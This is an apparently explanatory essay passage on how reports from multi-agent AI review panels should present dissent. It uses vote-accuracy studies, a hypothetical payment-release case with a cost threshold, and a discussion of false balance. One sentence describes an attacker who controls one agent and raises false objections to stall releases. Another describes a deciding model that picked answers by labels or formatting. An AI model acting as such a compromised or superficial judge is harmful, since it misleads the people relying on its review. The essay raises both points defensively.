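That is encouraging for a report with one clear dissent. When a panel splits 3 to 2, it may be better to tell the user the question is unsettled and start with the evidence that would settle it. But the splits in this experiment came from the advisers' real predictions, so the unanimous cases were probably easier. Also, no group saw a split panel with the dissent hidden.

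In Shu's main experiment, seven AI judges assessed 3,241 computer programs, and when they split 4 to 3, the majority was right only 62% of the time. In those close cases, Shu ran about a fifth of each program's tests and used the result in place of the majority's verdict. Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%, and only 16% of the programs needed the tests. Relying on the tests for every program, without the judges, would have raised accuracy to 87.6%. The tests had an advantage because they came from the set that defined the correct answer. Even so, when a test is easy to run, it makes sense to run it before asking for more opinions.

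Less evidence supports a written reply to the dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), employees can attach their objections to a document as it moves up for approval, and receive a response if they ask for one. An older NRC directive on appeals by dissenting staff requires the commission to explain its final decision to them. But *Stifling Dissent*, by the US watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which official dissent channels had changed a policy or made an agency seriously reconsider it. A reply at least shows that the decision-maker has read the objection. It should come before the decision takes effect, unlike the FDA's memo on aducanumab.

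### A release that four agents support and one opposes

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of its payment software on Friday. Five agents review it, and after discussion four support the release and one opposes it. The release manager receives this report:

> **Payment software, version 4.2**
>
> **Finding:** Four of five agents recommend release on Friday. Agents A, B and C run on the same model.
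>
> **Main dissent, from agent E:** "If a customer's connection drops during a payment, the software tries again with a new payment number. The bank won't recognise the second attempt as a repeat and may charge the customer twice." Agent E reached this view independently and repeated it in four of five fresh runs.
>
> **First answers:** Three agents favoured release and two opposed it. Agent B switched to release during the discussion without citing new evidence.
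>
> **Votes on the premises:** The software passes its existing tests (5 to 0). Those tests don't cover dropped connections (5 to 0). The bank would block a repeated charge (4 to 1).
>
> **What would settle it:** Drop the connection during 1,000 trial payments and count the double charges. The test takes three hours.
>
> **Agent E's record:** It has been the only agent opposing a release 50 times. Follow-up checks confirmed its objection 6 times (12%).
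>
> **Costs, set by the release manager:** A bad release costs 20 times as much as an unneeded delay. Delay is better if the chance that agent E is right exceeds 4.8%.
>
> **Release manager's reply:** "I'm holding the release until we have run the test. None of the four agents showed that the bank would block a charge with a new number. If the test finds no double charges, we'll release on Friday afternoon."

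The manager would not know from the final vote alone that three of the four supporters are copies, that one of them changed sides without new evidence, or that the dispute depends on how the bank handles repeated charges.

To find the threshold, let *q* be the chance that agent E is right, and count an unneeded delay as a cost of 1. Releasing costs 20 if agent E is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 20*q*. Delaying costs 1 if agent E is wrong and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 1 − *q*. Delay is better when:

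20*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/21

That is about 4.8%. If a needed delay also counts as a loss of 1, the threshold rises only slightly, to 5%.

If the objection has a 12% chance of being right, releasing has an expected loss of 2.4 and delaying 0.88. Over the 50 past objections, always releasing would have led to a total loss of 120 (six bad releases at 20 each), and always delaying to a total of 44. Delay was the better policy even though agent E was wrong 44 times out of 50.

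The answer depends heavily on how much more harm a bad release does than an unneeded delay. If it does *R* times as much, the threshold is 1/(*R* + 1).

| Cost of a bad release, in unneeded delays | Delay if the chance exceeds | Better choice at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Release |
| 5 | 16.7% | Release |
| 20 | 4.8% | Delay |
| 100 | 1.0% | Delay |

At 12%, the better choice changes when a bad release costs about 7.3 times as much as a delay. Two managers could therefore agree on every fact in the report and still decide differently, so the report should state the cost ratio and who chose it.

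The three-hour test is better here than releasing at once or accepting a full delay. Suppose running the test adds a loss of 0.1, and it catches a fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The expected loss is then 0.1 for the test plus 0.12 × 0.1 × 20 for faults it misses, or 0.34 in total. Shu's method would skip the test after a 4 to 1 vote, because changing one vote could not change the majority. That makes sense when only the vote matters, but not when a 5% chance of harm is enough to change the decision.

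### Why the chance must come from the system's own record

The calculation depends on the 12% being accurate, and an estimate from elsewhere could be badly wrong. If five agents are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the lone agent in a 4 to 1 split is right only once in 730 times, or 0.14%. At that rate, which is far below the threshold, the manager should release.

Real models share errors, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. When the models split 8 to 1, the majority was right only 78.7% of the time, compared with the 99.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The lone model was not always right when the majority was wrong, because each question had three possible answers. Lone agents' success in *Minority Sentinel* also varied widely by subject, so a manager who used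 a figure from elsewhere could easily make the wrong decision.

*Minority Sentinel* also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is one reason its classifier's thresholds for siding with the lone agent are so high. A system tuned that way would ignore agent E, even though the manager should act on a much smaller chance that E is right.

A confidence score can't replace a record either, as the tests of Liu's Meta Council showed.

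To build a useful record, the company has to investigate every objection, including those that led to a delay. If it counts an objection as correct only when customers suffer harm, every objection that prevented harm will count as a false alarm. The company also needs enough cases. With 6 confirmed objections out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, entirely above the threshold. With 1 out of 8, it would run from about 2% to 47%, and the company could not tell from the record alone whether the true rate was above the threshold.

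### False balance

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that it often comes from journalists' wish to be fair, which works for opinions but not for verifiable facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds that it gives fringe views undue legitimacy.

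If an AI report gives the majority's case and the dissent equal columns, a 4 to 1 vote will look like an even split. A prompt can have a similar effect. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tells a model that its sources may be slanted and that it should "weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally". That is sensible if the sources are slanted, but if one side has better evidence, the model might understate the difference.

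In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models drifted towards false balance when users were sceptical about science, and one asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly. A template that requires a dissent in every report may therefore pose a greater risk of false balance than the models' own habits.

The simplest safeguard is to state, beside the dissent, the chance that it is correct. Without that figure, a reader may take one vote in five to mean a 20% chance, when the true figure could be 1% or 40%. Leaving the dissent out would favor the majority. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that on factual tasks, a majority of agents changed people's opinions faster and further than a minority did, so readers may already give minorities too little weight.

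### Assigned dissents, and too many of them

A developer can always get a dissent by asking for one, and this can help during a discussion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions under some conditions. It also notes that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold. But the AI that Lee and colleagues tested spoke up every eight turns, so its interventions didn't indicate that the group had made a mistake.

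The U.S. Intelligence Community requires its analysts to consider alternatives. This is good practice, but an alternative included because of a rule is not evidence that anybody believes it. An AI report should therefore label assigned dissent and leave it out of the vote. If an assigned opponent finds a real fault, the report should present the fault and the evidence for it, but not count the opponent as having changed its position.

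Large panels also produce too many genuine dissents. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions. By the same reasoning, a panel of five such advisers has at least one dissenter on about 41% of questions. A manager who received full dissents that often would probably stop reading them.

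Smaller panels would help, probably with little loss of accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba found that enlarging a small panel did not further improve people's accuracy. In Kohli's tests, five models provided about 90% of the independent information available from nine. The report can also merge objections that rest on the same premise, print only the strongest in full, and put the others in a log.

### Persuasive objections that are wrong

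A detailed argument can mislead readers whichever side it supports. In one of Shu's cases, a program used a short formula to count certain numbers. The formula was correct, but one judge offered a mistaken derivation of its own, and the panel rejected the program 4 to 3. The tests showed the program worked.

Wrong minorities can also hold firm and sound confident, as some did when the *Minority Sentinel* classifier wrongly overturned the majority. Zhu and colleagues describe a deciding model that chose between opinions by the speakers' labels or the text's formatting instead of checking the medical facts. A label such as "security expert" could give agent E's objection more influence than it deserves, so agent E's record is a better guide.

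In the release example, the company loses three hours to a persuasive but wrong dissent. Without a quick test, the damage would be greater, and an attacker who controlled one agent could delay release after release until the agent's false alarms discredited it. To limit this, the company can require each objection to cite a line of code or a document that somebody can check.

There is a case for removing an objection once a check has shown it is wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research in which false claims swayed people even when the claims came with a fact-check.

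### When to report no dissent

The company should set the rule for leaving out dissents in advance, so that nobody can use it to remove an inconvenient one. NASA offers a starting point, because it does not accept objections that amount to "I would prefer…" as formal dissents. An AI report could leave out a dissent if any one of these conditions holds:

- The user would make the same decision even if the dissent were correct.
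- A test or an original document has shown that it is wrong.
- The system's record puts even the highest plausible chance that it is right below the cost threshold.

The condition about the record is hard to meet. With a threshold of 1/21, we would need 62 comparable objections from a system, all of them wrong, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 21 such objections are right. If a bad release were 100 times as bad as a delay, we would need 302. A new system has no such record, so it should report every dissent that could change the decision until somebody has shown that dissent to be wrong.

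When the rule removes a dissent, the report should still contain a line such as "One of five agents disagreed, but a test showed that its objection was wrong", with a link to the full text. If all the first answers agreed, the report should state that instead and name the models. It should also give the panel's error rate when unanimous, if the company has measured it. In Kohli's tests, nine models from seven families all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them.
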